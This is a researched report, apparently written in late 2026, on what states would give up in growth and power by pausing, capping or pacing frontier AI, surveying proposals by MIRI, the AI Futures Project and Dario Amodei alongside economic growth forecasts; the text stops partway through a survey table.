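# What states would give up, in growth and military power, by restraining frontier AI

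## What does a state give up when it restrains frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. A small number of companies in the United States and China do most of that work. Proposals to slow or stop it go back to at least 2023. Their supporters worry about people losing control of AI systems, cyberattacks and biological weapons made with AI's help, and economic upheaval. Governments, meanwhile, hope the technology will bring benefits, above all faster growth, better medicine and military strength. Under an international agreement to restrain frontier AI, each state would accept smaller or later benefits in return for lower risk. People disagree about how much states would give up, in good part because they count different things.

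Restraint here means any agreed limit on frontier AI development. A pause stops developers from building more capable models for a set time or until some condition is met. A cap sets a lasting limit on capability or on the computing power that developers may use to train a model. Pacing lets development continue at a deliberately slower rate.

### Three proposals and an accord

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a detailed proposal for a cap, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. MIRI's researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to end in disaster if companies build it with today's methods. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above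 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The cap is low enough that nobody could lawfully repeat the training runs of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24.

The draft also restricts some AI research, because better algorithms let developers get more out of the same computing power. Existing models would stay in use. The restrictions would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades, so the scheme resembles a very long pause, but it counts as a cap because it sets a ceiling on training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement's drawbacks include giving up beneficial AI capabilities and the American technological lead, as well as losses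 to industry and financial markets.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a shorter-lived alternative called "Plan A". In it the United States and China cooperate on a pause in frontier research, which the news site Semafor says would last a couple of years, while existing AI keeps spreading through the economy and driving growth. Lifland (2026), writing for the same group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a longer international slowdown.

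Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for pacing frontier AI rather than pausing it. Training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm it. He proposes three steps: giving independent evaluators employee-like access inside each company, setting common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger.

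The length of a pause in AI development is a poor guide to how long a state waits for the technology. In a second essay, from November 2026, Amodei suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next. Lifland estimates that this rule would delay AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months if it applied to every incremental improvement, which is a generous assumption. Lifland also estimates that a six-week delay to a single large training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. Both figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland suspects that the second is a little too low.

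The one document that governments and companies have actually signed involves no delay at all. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the term that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use in place of "AI". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, sets out its terms. Each company is to put in place:

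- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The companies also agree to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. Its text allows for the four layers to become law later, but, as Gan points out, even a binding version would let each company develop as fast as it liked. The Accord is therefore not restraint as this report uses the term, and a state that adopted something similar would give up very little beyond the cost of the audits. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start".

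### The gap between two paths

Forgone value is the difference between what a state would have without restraint and what it has with restraint. Both are paths over time, and nobody will observe more than one of them, so any estimate rests on two forecasts. The forecast of the unrestrained path usually affects the estimate most, because only that path includes the large and uncertain gains from future models.

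None of the three proposals takes existing models out of use, so a state would keep whatever those models add to the economy with or without restraint. Comparing a world with AI to a world without it therefore overstates what a state gives up through restraint. Semafor's columnist believes that current capabilities could feed years of innovation and growth, given enough data centres. That is a journalist's judgement, not a measurement, but the larger those gains are, the smaller the share of AI's total benefit that restraint puts at stake.

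Restraint could even free computing power for customers. Gan models three competing companies that each devote half of their computing power to research on stronger models, 5% to safety and 45% to serving customers. Under the common rule that is best for the three companies as a group, research on stronger models falls to less than 0.1% of computing power and the freed capacity goes to customers, whose share roughly doubles. Gan cautions that the model doesn't include prices or demand, so it cannot show that customers end up better off.

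### A worked example

A state's gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything its economy produces in a year. Economists divide GDP growth into the contributions of capital, labour and total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital and the usual measure of technical progress. In a state with a GDP of $1 trillion that grows by 2% a year, capital might contribute 1 percentage point, labour 0.4 and TFP 0.6. If stronger AI raised the TFP contribution to 1.6 points and left the others unchanged, GDP would grow by 3% a year. That is a rise of 1 percentage point, or 50%, in the growth rate, and a careless reader can mistake these two descriptions of the same change for very different claims.

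After 15 years, GDP is $1.56 trillion on the faster path and $1.35 trillion on the slower one, a gap of $212 billion. The faster economy is about 16% larger than the slower one, since (1.03/1.02)^15 is about 1.158, and the slower economy is about 14% smaller than the faster one.

One year of slower growth reduces output much less. If growth is 2% instead of 3% for one year, output ends up $10 billion, or about 1%, lower than it would have been. If growth then returns to 3%, output stays about 1% lower permanently. If the economy instead grows by about 4% in the second year, it returns to its old path, and the only loss is the first year's $10 billion.

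Economists add up losses from different years by converting each one to its present value, the equivalent amount today. A loss of X dollars in t years has a present value of X/(1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. In the table, r is 5%, the unrestrained economy grows by 3% every year, and the total includes losses in all future years.

| Growth of 2% instead of 3% | Output after 15 years, against the unrestrained path | Present value of the loss |
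|---|---|---|
| For one year, caught up in the next | Equal | $9.5 billion |
| For one year, never caught up | 1% lower | $500 billion |
| For 15 years, never caught up | 14% lower | $6.2 trillion |
| For ever | 14% lower, and falling further behind | $17.5 trillion |

The same slow year costs about fifty times as much if the economy never catches up. The estimates also depend heavily on the discount rate and on how many years are counted. At a discount rate of 4% instead of 5%, the $500 billion becomes $1 trillion; at 5% but with only the first 15 years counted, it falls to $125 billion. An estimate of the cost of restraint therefore means little unless the reader knows what it assumes about catch-up, the discount rate and the time horizon.

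### What kind of loss

Whether a state catches up depends partly on how AI affects its economy. If AI raises output once, say by 10%, and growth then returns to normal, a state that waits two years reaches the path it would otherwise have followed, but two years late. If AI instead permanently adds one percentage point to the growth rate, a state that waits two years stays about 2% behind indefinitely, unless it can grow even faster for a while.

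What a state gives up also depends on how much other progress continues during the delay. Gan assumes that the stock of computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do, so a company that slows down reaches each later stage with more chips. Under this assumption, halving the share of computing power that goes to research means that AI surpassing human scientists arrives in about 22 months instead of 18. The delay would be longer if restraint discouraged investors from building data centres, and longer still under MIRI's draft, which also holds back research on algorithms.

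When restraint only postpones AI's benefits, the loss still depends heavily on the length of the delay. If AI would add a fixed percentage to GDP every year from some date onwards, then at the table's growth and discount rates a two-year delay would reduce the present value of that benefit by about 4%, and a thirty-year delay by about 44%. The shorter delay is roughly Plan A's, and the longer is on the scale of the decades that Scher and colleagues contemplate. Even in a short delay, some losses are permanent for the people who bear them, however much growth follows. Amodei mentions a father who died of a disease only a few years before doctors could cure it.

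The estimates so far are gross figures, which count what AI would bring if nothing went badly wrong. A net figure allows for the chance that something does. In Gan's main scenario, racing companies get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe on the way. A shared rule stretches this to 69 months and cuts the probability to about 6%. A gross estimate counts only the 51-month delay, while a net estimate also counts the rise in the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to 94%, which makes the delay look well worth accepting. If the initial probability of catastrophe is 25%, a case Gan also considers, the rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller gain to set against the delay. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and presents it as part of a scenario, so the exact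 numbers deserve little weight. But they do show how an economist who calls a pause expensive and a safety researcher who calls it well worthwhile could agree about its effect on GDP. Scher and colleagues reason in net terms from the start, and accept every sacrifice on their list because they regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as intolerable.

A state may also care more about how it compares with its rivals than about what it has. The White House web page *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* presents AI as a race in which whoever builds the largest "ecosystem" sets global standards and gains the economic and security benefits. On that view, what a state gives up by pausing depends on who else pauses. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They also expect the United States to lose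 its lead under a joint agreement, whereas Amodei believes coordinated pacing could preserve it. The form of restraint probably explains much of this disagreement, since a fixed ceiling lets everyone below it catch up with those who have already reached it.

Finally, governments decide based on what they believe they would lose, and they may be very wrong. Basu reports that Trump says AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. A president who believes that will expect to lose an enormous amount from even a short pause, whatever economists estimate. A government that underestimates its losses may sign an agreement readily, then leave once it sees the gains it is giving up.

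### Why the price matters for an agreement

A state has reason to join an agreement if it expects to gain more than it gives up, or G > F + C. Here G is what it gains, mainly lower risk and some assurance that its rivals are also holding back; F is the value it forgoes; and C is the burdens of taking part, which under MIRI's draft include inspectors in data centres and the possible leak of sensitive information. Each government estimates these amounts from its own figures and beliefs, so an agreement that would benefit the world as a whole can still fail because one indispensable state's estimate of F is too high.

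Negotiators can shift the balance. Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would turn to economic sanctions if those offers fell short. How large the offers or sanctions must be depends on F. For the trillion-dollar economy above, one year of slower growth might call for an inducement worth $10 billion if its government expects to catch up, or $500 billion if it doesn't.

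## How do economists get from AI capability to a growth forecast?

The worked example in the last section assumed that stronger AI adds one percentage point to yearly growth. Published forecasts range from less than a tenth of a point to more than ten points, so the choice of forecast can matter as much as the discount rate or the assumption about catch-up.

Most economists use one of two methods. Task accounting adds up what AI saves on the work people already do. Growth theory treats AI systems as extra workers and researchers, and models how an economy would grow if it could build more of them on demand.

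### Task accounting

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who published it in 2024. He relies on Hulten's theorem, which says that when a task gets cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by roughly the saving times the task's share of spending. If a task makes up 2% of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 10%, TFP rises by about 0.2%. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, break the sum over all tasks into four numbers:

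TFP gain over ten years = share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where using AI pays × labour cost saved × labour's share of the cost

Acemoglu's inputs were:

- 19.9% for exposure, from a study that rated which tasks language models could speed up or take over;
- 23% for the tasks where AI pays, from a study of computer vision in American firms;
- 27% for the labour cost saved, from experiments with customer service agents and professional writers;
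- 57% for labour's share.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 is about 0.007, so TFP rises by 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. In the last section's trillion-dollar economy, the ten-year gain adds about $7 billion to annual output by the end of the decade.

Aghion and Bunel keep Acemoglu's formula and labour's share, but change the other three inputs. They put exposure at 60%, using a study that rated human abilities instead of tasks. They raise the share of tasks where using AI is profitable to 50%, because computing has been getting about 22% cheaper each year. They raise the cost saving to 40%, partly by including an experiment with programmers that Acemoglu had set aside because its task was too narrow. These changes multiply the estimate by about 3, 2.2 and 1.5, raising it from 0.07 to 0.68 percentage points a year. With the lowest and highest values they found for each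 input, the range is 0.07 to 1.24.

The adjustment for cheaper computing has the best support, since a fixed 23% implies that no additional firm would start using AI as costs fall over ten years. That adjustment alone would raise Acemoglu's figure to about 0.15. The 60% figure has weaker support because it is a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is similar.

Economists who start from the same ratings can reach very different estimates of how much of the economy is exposed to AI. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that 40% of GDP is exposed, about twice Acemoglu's share. Both economists count a task as exposed if AI could do more than half of it. The original raters gave a score of 0.5 to tasks where AI could do between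 50% and 90% of the work. Acemoglu read that score as exactly 50% and excluded those tasks, while Arnon includes them.

Arnon also adds a timetable for adoption, based on how quickly workplaces took up personal computers, the web and cloud computing. On this timetable, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025 and 0.2 points at its peak in 2032, after which the boost fades to less than 0.04 points. GDP is 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. Arnon's very preliminary estimate is that AI would reduce US federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035. Nearly all the benefit is a one-time rise in the level of output, which a pause would delay but not eliminate.

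The OECD, the research body of mostly rich countries, works industry by industry. *Miracle or Myth?*, by its economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief, accounts for likely adoption rates and the links between industries, such as cheaper legal work lowering banks' costs. It estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to growth in labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour. Their follow-up, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, puts the annual labour productivity gain at 0.4 to 1.3 points in countries with large finance and technology sectors, such as the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. The range within each country depends on how fast firms adopt AI. The newest version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*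 (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), covers 65 American industries and estimates TFP gains of up to 0.9 points a year.

An estimate based on actual use is higher still. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one from Anthropic, which applied the same accounting to records of how people use its model Claude and got 0.7 to 1.8 points a year.

Two cruder approaches give similar estimates. Aghion and Bunel note that annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points when electricity spread through European industry in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the digital boom that began in the mid-1990s. Both waves ended, and growth then fell below its earlier rate. The economist Jonathan Haskel instead extrapolates from investment in software, data and other intangible assets. MS2Discovery's talk announcement, *Distinguished visiting speaker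 AI as an innovation*, puts his estimates at up to 1 point of labour productivity growth a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

### What task accounting measures

Most of these estimates are based on the models of 2023 and 2024. The experiments tested people working with help from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. People now hand whole tasks to AI. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate, based on conversations with Claude, that AI makes people about five times as productive on a task, compared with gains of 14% to 56% in the early experiments. The fivefold figure probably overstates the gain, since people bring AI the tasks it does well, and Korinek and colleagues themselves start from much smaller gains.

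The age of the inputs matters even more when estimating how much growth a state would give up by restraining AI. The proposals in the last section leave existing models in use, so a forecast based on what GPT-4 could do mostly measures benefits that the state would keep. Neither 0.07 nor 0.68 points should therefore be taken as the growth a state would lose each year from a pause.

Arnon notes that task accounting also leaves out new products, new kinds of work, changes in quality and AI's effect on innovation. The formula is an approximation that gets less accurate as the gains get larger, because it ignores how spending moves between tasks. Economists usually turn to growth theory to study what much stronger future models might do.

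### AI as worker and researcher

In the long run, income per person grows mainly because people find new ideas, which everyone can use at once. Economists commonly write the production of ideas as

dA/dt = ν × R^λ × A^φ

where A is the stock of ideas, R is the effort that goes into research, and ν is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas, ν × R^λ × A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last, and growth slows down unless research effort keeps rising.

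The evidence suggests φ is far below 1. Korinek and colleagues set λ at 1 and 1 − φ at 2.86, based on earlier estimates of how quickly research productivity has fallen. With these values, research spending has to rise about 4.8% a year just to keep ideas growing at 1.67% a year.

The supply of human researchers grows slowly, but machines that do research could be multiplied quickly. Suppose each 1% rise in the stock of ideas leads to a k% rise in research effort. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λk + φ − 1), and it accelerates if λk is greater than 1 − φ. With the numbers above, k has to exceed 2.86. In today's economy k is roughly 1, since better ideas make the economy richer and research budgets rise in proportion. If machines could do all the work, k could be much higher, because the extra output would pay for more machines, which would produce more output and do more research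 without needing more people. In the equation, growth then speeds up until output becomes infinite at a finite date. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, discusses the conditions for such a "singularity". No real economy could reach one, but the mathematics shows that standard theory sets no fixed upper limit on the growth rate.

A similar loop may have operated before. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy describes a cycle in which more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Growth sped up for thousands of years, but the cycle ended around 1880 because people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI workers would restart it, since a richer economy can build more of them.

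### Bottlenecks

Work that machines can't do usually stops the acceleration. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy can replace the output of one task with that of another. When it is below 1, tasks complement each other, so a hospital with unlimited diagnoses still needs nurses.

Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5. At that value, if labour is the only input, AI does a share f of all tasks for free, and the workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f)^2.

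| Share of tasks AI does for free | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2 times |
| 50% | 4 times |
| 90% | 100 times |

If AI did 30% of tasks for free, output would double once. Annual growth would be about 7 points higher during the change if it took ten years, but less than 2 points higher if it took forty. Much of the argument over explosive growth is therefore about how fast automation happens and how much of the economy it leaves out.

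The same reasoning applies to research. Aghion and Bunel point out that AI can suggest millions of new materials, but somebody still has to test them in a laboratory.

Charles Jones of Stanford, who co-wrote both Korinek's paper and the chapter on singularities, calls the unautomated tasks "weak links". He expects them to slow AI's effects but not prevent them (Jones 2026, *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*). American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones thinks that growth could pass 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, but that the change would take decades.

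### The case for explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), of the research institute Epoch AI, make the fullest case that growth could go much higher. Explosive growth usually means about 30% a year, ten times the historical rate, which would double the world economy in under three years. The paper gives three reasons to take this possibility seriously. First, AI workers restore the feedback loop between output and ideas. Second, their number can grow very quickly, because factories can make chips much faster than families can raise children. Third, if AI takes over many tasks within a few years, output jumps during those years even if growth slows afterwards.

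The last reason is the most robust because it holds even if there are bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the argument, says that automation short of 100% can still produce a short surge if it happens in under ten years. It also concedes that nobody knows how much computing power an adequate substitute for a human worker would need, or what the robots would cost. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want. They conclude that none of them decisively rules out explosive growth, which is compatible with thinking it unlikely.

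Later models estimate how much automation rapid growth would require. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI does 30% of all economically useful tasks, and 30% growth requires between 50% and 70% of tasks. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column in World Commerce Review, describes a model in which AI also improves the technology behind AI. The threshold in that model is only 13%, and automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in ordinary production. But the model sets the elasticity between tasks at exactly 1, which rules out strong bottlenecks, so the 13% deserves little weight as a prediction.

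Both sides can find some support in history. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu argues that growth also accelerated enormously after the invention of farming and again with the Industrial Revolution, and that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. The economist Matt Clancy answers, in a passage that appears in AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction*, that a decade of 20% annual growth would contain about ninety years of progress. He doubts that economists can learn much from growth models about conditions so unlike those the models were built to explain. Catch-up growth is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a poorer country can copy existing technology, while the leading economy has to invent it.

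### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

The most detailed recent attempt to connect AI capability with GDP is a model by Korinek, Jones and three co-authors, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026. The institute belongs to Anthropic, which makes Claude and has an obvious interest in how people see AI's economic value. Jones has been a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford. The model's starting point for AI use comes partly from Claude usage data. Acemoglu and other outside economists commented on a draft, but Anthropic didn't ask them to endorse the results.

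The model begins with task accounting and adds capital, wages and unemployment. It covers the United States up to the start of 2030. In the model, AI affects only cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. The main inputs are the share of tasks AI can affect, how often people use it on those tasks, the productivity gain from each use, and how often AI replaces the worker instead of helping. Two other inputs are how many new tasks appear for people and how easily displaced workers find other jobs.

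| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it on them | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where used | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP above the path without AI | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
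| GDP growth over the past year | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where readers can enter their own assumptions, puts American GDP in 2030 at $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion and $44.4 trillion in the three scenarios. Without AI, the economy in this model grows by 2% a year, so the gain from AI is about $0.5 trillion, $2.8 trillion or $10.9 trillion in 2030 alone, at 2025 prices.

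The substantial scenario shows how the calculation works. AI touches 12% of tasks, the gain on each is 0.45 in logarithms, and labour's share of income is 0.6, so TFP rises by about 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3%. GDP rises by 8.3%. Most of the difference comes from investment, because machines become more profitable as they take over work, and the capital stock ends up 14% larger. A gap of this size is easy to miss when comparing a TFP forecast with a GDP forecast.

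For the same reason, the results depend on how readily investors supply capital. The main version assumes that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting it. If it grows by only 1%, because chips, power or savings are scarce, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% higher in 2030 instead of 32%. If capital is available without limit at the old price, GDP is 43% higher. In the substantial scenario, the gain varies less, from 6.4% to 10%. Korinek and colleagues admit that their 3% figure is higher than five years of ordinary saving would imply, but argue that data centres attract money from all over the world and take only a year or two to build.

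Scarce capital also changes who gains. In the extreme scenario's main version, total labour income is almost the same as without AI, and nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital. If capital is harder to add, the average wage is 9% lower than it would have been without AI.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and don't call them predictions. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults. The typical answers about AI's abilities and use imply GDP about 8.6% higher by 2030, close to the substantial scenario, but public expectations are weak evidence of what will happen.

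The model barely tests the feedback loop that interests growth theorists, in which AI speeds up research and the new ideas lead to further automation. Faster research adds well under 1% to output by 2030 in every scenario, partly because the model assumes that new ideas don't lead to further automation. If AI systems do speed up the development of their successors, modelers can include the effect only by assuming larger gains per task. Korinek and colleagues call their research effect a likely lower bound, and Anthropic reports that more than one reviewer thought it too small. The model also leaves out advanced robots, financial crises and catastrophes. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one was already too low given the data.

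### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Dario Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10% or 15% a year, and others in the industry have named much higher figures. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect the explosion in AI capabilities to continue but think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. That is still enormous, since an economy growing at 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years. They suggest first estimating how much richer a country will be after 15 years, then working out the growth rate. A forecast of 16.6% growth, for example, implies an economy ten times as large by then.

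They accept that textbook theory allows growth to explode. But for growth to reach double digits soon, they argue, five things must all be true:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, and technology improves explosively as a result.

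Very fast growth does seem to require rapid automation, but probably not automation of the whole economy. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth passes 15% with AI doing 30% of all work and no progress in robotics, and Epoch AI's model gives similar results. That scenario requires the share of work done with AI to rise about twentyfold in three and a half years, from 1.4% to 30%. In Arnon's figures, 40% to 50% of workers used earlier technologies ten years after launch, and a worker who uses a tool may do only a small part of the job with it. Generative AI has spread somewhat faster than earlier technologies, but not nearly fast enough to safely assume the extreme scenario.

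Spending is harder to judge. As AI makes some goods very cheap, people may spend a growing share of their income on things that still need human labour or scarce land, and slow progress there would then hold down average growth. Epoch AI includes this "Baumol effect" and still gets growth above 20%, with an elasticity between tasks of about 0.6. But estimates of the elasticity differ widely, and growth forecasts are sensitive to it. In the simple economy above, free AI for 30% of tasks raises output by 104% if the elasticity is 0.5, and by 61% if it is 0.25. Moll and Imas may well be right about this, but there isn't yet enough evidence to tell.

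The best support for their doubts about investment comes from a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania. In it, automation leads to annual growth of either 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). A simple calculation shows why saving matters. If machines do all the work, growth equals the share of output saved divided by the capital needed per unit of output, minus depreciation. With 3.5 units of capital per unit of output and 5% depreciation, the values in Anthropic's model, saving 30% of output gives growth of 3.6% a year, and saving 60% gives 12%. Much more productive machines would lower the saving required, so double-digit growth remains possible even here, but clever software alone would not be enough to produce it.

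The condition about cyber incidents differs from the others because restraint might affect it. Anthropic's scenarios and the task-accounting estimates don't subtract the damage from destructive attacks, so they may overstate what a state gives up by slowing down. But occasional attacks would have to be very costly, or keep getting worse, to lower growth by several percentage points year after year.

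Of Moll and Imas's five conditions, explosive progress in research is the least necessary for a short boom. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% with almost no help from research, because AI takes over a lot of work very quickly. That growth ends once the work has moved to machines. To keep growth in double digits for decades, an economy would need either faster discovery or machines that can do nearly everything and build more of themselves. The five conditions are therefore a good guide to sustained double-digit growth, but they are stricter than necessary for a year or two of it.

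Moll has also published a bet that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. This is a weaker claim than the essay's, since if growth reached 12%, Moll would win the bet but the essay would be wrong.

Annual growth of 4% to 5% is a sensible central forecast if AI keeps improving, with a real chance of a brief period above 10%. Growth of 4.5% instead of 2% for 15 years would leave an economy about 44% larger, so even the sceptics' figure implies far larger stakes than Acemoglu's. Many informed people will disagree. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a compendium by the economist Tom Cunningham, shows that AI insiders and economists fall into two camps with very different forecasts. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that the camps stayed far apart even when they had incentives to find common ground, and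 suggests that their prior beliefs may be the cause.

### The forecasts side by side

The table shows how many percentage points AI adds to annual growth. TFP figures leave out the effect of extra investment, so they are lower than labour productivity or GDP figures based on the same assumptions. Where a source gives only total growth, the table subtracts 2 percentage points, roughly the American growth rate without AI.

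| Forecast | Method | Date | Horizon | Points of growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Task accounting | 2024 | 10 years | 0.07 (TFP) |
| Aghion and Bunel | Task accounting | June 2024 | 10 years | 0.68, range 0.07–1.24 (TFP) |
| Aghion and Bunel | Comparison with electricity and digital technology | June 2024 | 10 years | 0.8–1.3 (productivity) |
| *Miracle or Myth?* (OECD) | Task accounting by industry | 2024 | 10 years | 0.25–0.6 (TFP) |
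| Arnon (Penn Wharton) | Task accounting with adoption timetable | September 2025 | To 2075 | 0.2 at the 2032 peak, later under 0.04 (TFP) |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Task accounting by industry, US | 2026 | 10 years | Up to 0.9 (TFP) |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Tasks, capital and labour market, US | September 2026 | Year to 2030 | 0.4 (GDP) |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Same | September 2026 | Year to 2030 | 3.4 (GDP) |
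| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Same | September 2026 | Year to 2030 | 13.4 (GDP) |
| Moll and Imas | Judgement informed by growth theory | September 2026 | 10–15 years | 2–3 (GDP) |
| Jones | Growth theory with weak links | Summer 2026 | Decades | Possibly more than 3, if AI automates nearly all weak links |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Growth theory | September 2023 | Once AI can replace most labour | Plausibly close to 30 (GDP) |

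## What do expert surveys and measured productivity say?

Most of the forecasts in the last section come from one team's model. Researchers have also collected forecasts from large groups of informed people and tried to measure how much AI has raised productivity so far.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, report the most detailed survey. Karger works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Kuusela at the Forecasting Research Institute. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they and their co-authors questioned five groups about the future of the American economy:

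- 69 academic economists, nearly all of whom study AI, growth or technological change;
- 27 employees of companies that build or apply frontier AI;
- 25 AI policy researchers at American think tanks;
- 38 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in past forecasting contests;
- 401 members of the American public.

The questions took about eight hours to answer, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Even so, only about 3% of the 4,866 invited experts finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger and less cited than those who didn't, and only two came from a list of Nobel laureates and other prominent names. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and location, which made little difference. They usually combine the industry and policy groups as "AI experts", so most results cover four groups.

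### Growth under slow, moderate and rapid progress

Respondents considered three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all software jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly businesses would use it.

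On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The other groups gave similar odds, with the chance of rapid progress ranging from 13% among superforecasters to 18% among the public.

Taking all these possibilities together, the median economist expects GDP to grow by 2.5% a year in both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, barely above the 2.4% average of the five years before 2025. But eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison are between 1.9% and 2.1% for the late 2020s, and the two that extend to the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%. An ageing population would normally slow growth, so the economists may expect AI to contribute more than the flat 2.5% suggests.

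The difference between the slow and rapid forecasts is the closest any survey comes to estimating the economic loss from a cap. The table gives each group's median forecasts and the gap between them. It also gives a smaller "expected" gap, which allows for the possibility that AI would progress slowly even without a cap.

| GDP growth a year | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
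|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, slow | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 2025–2029, moderate | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
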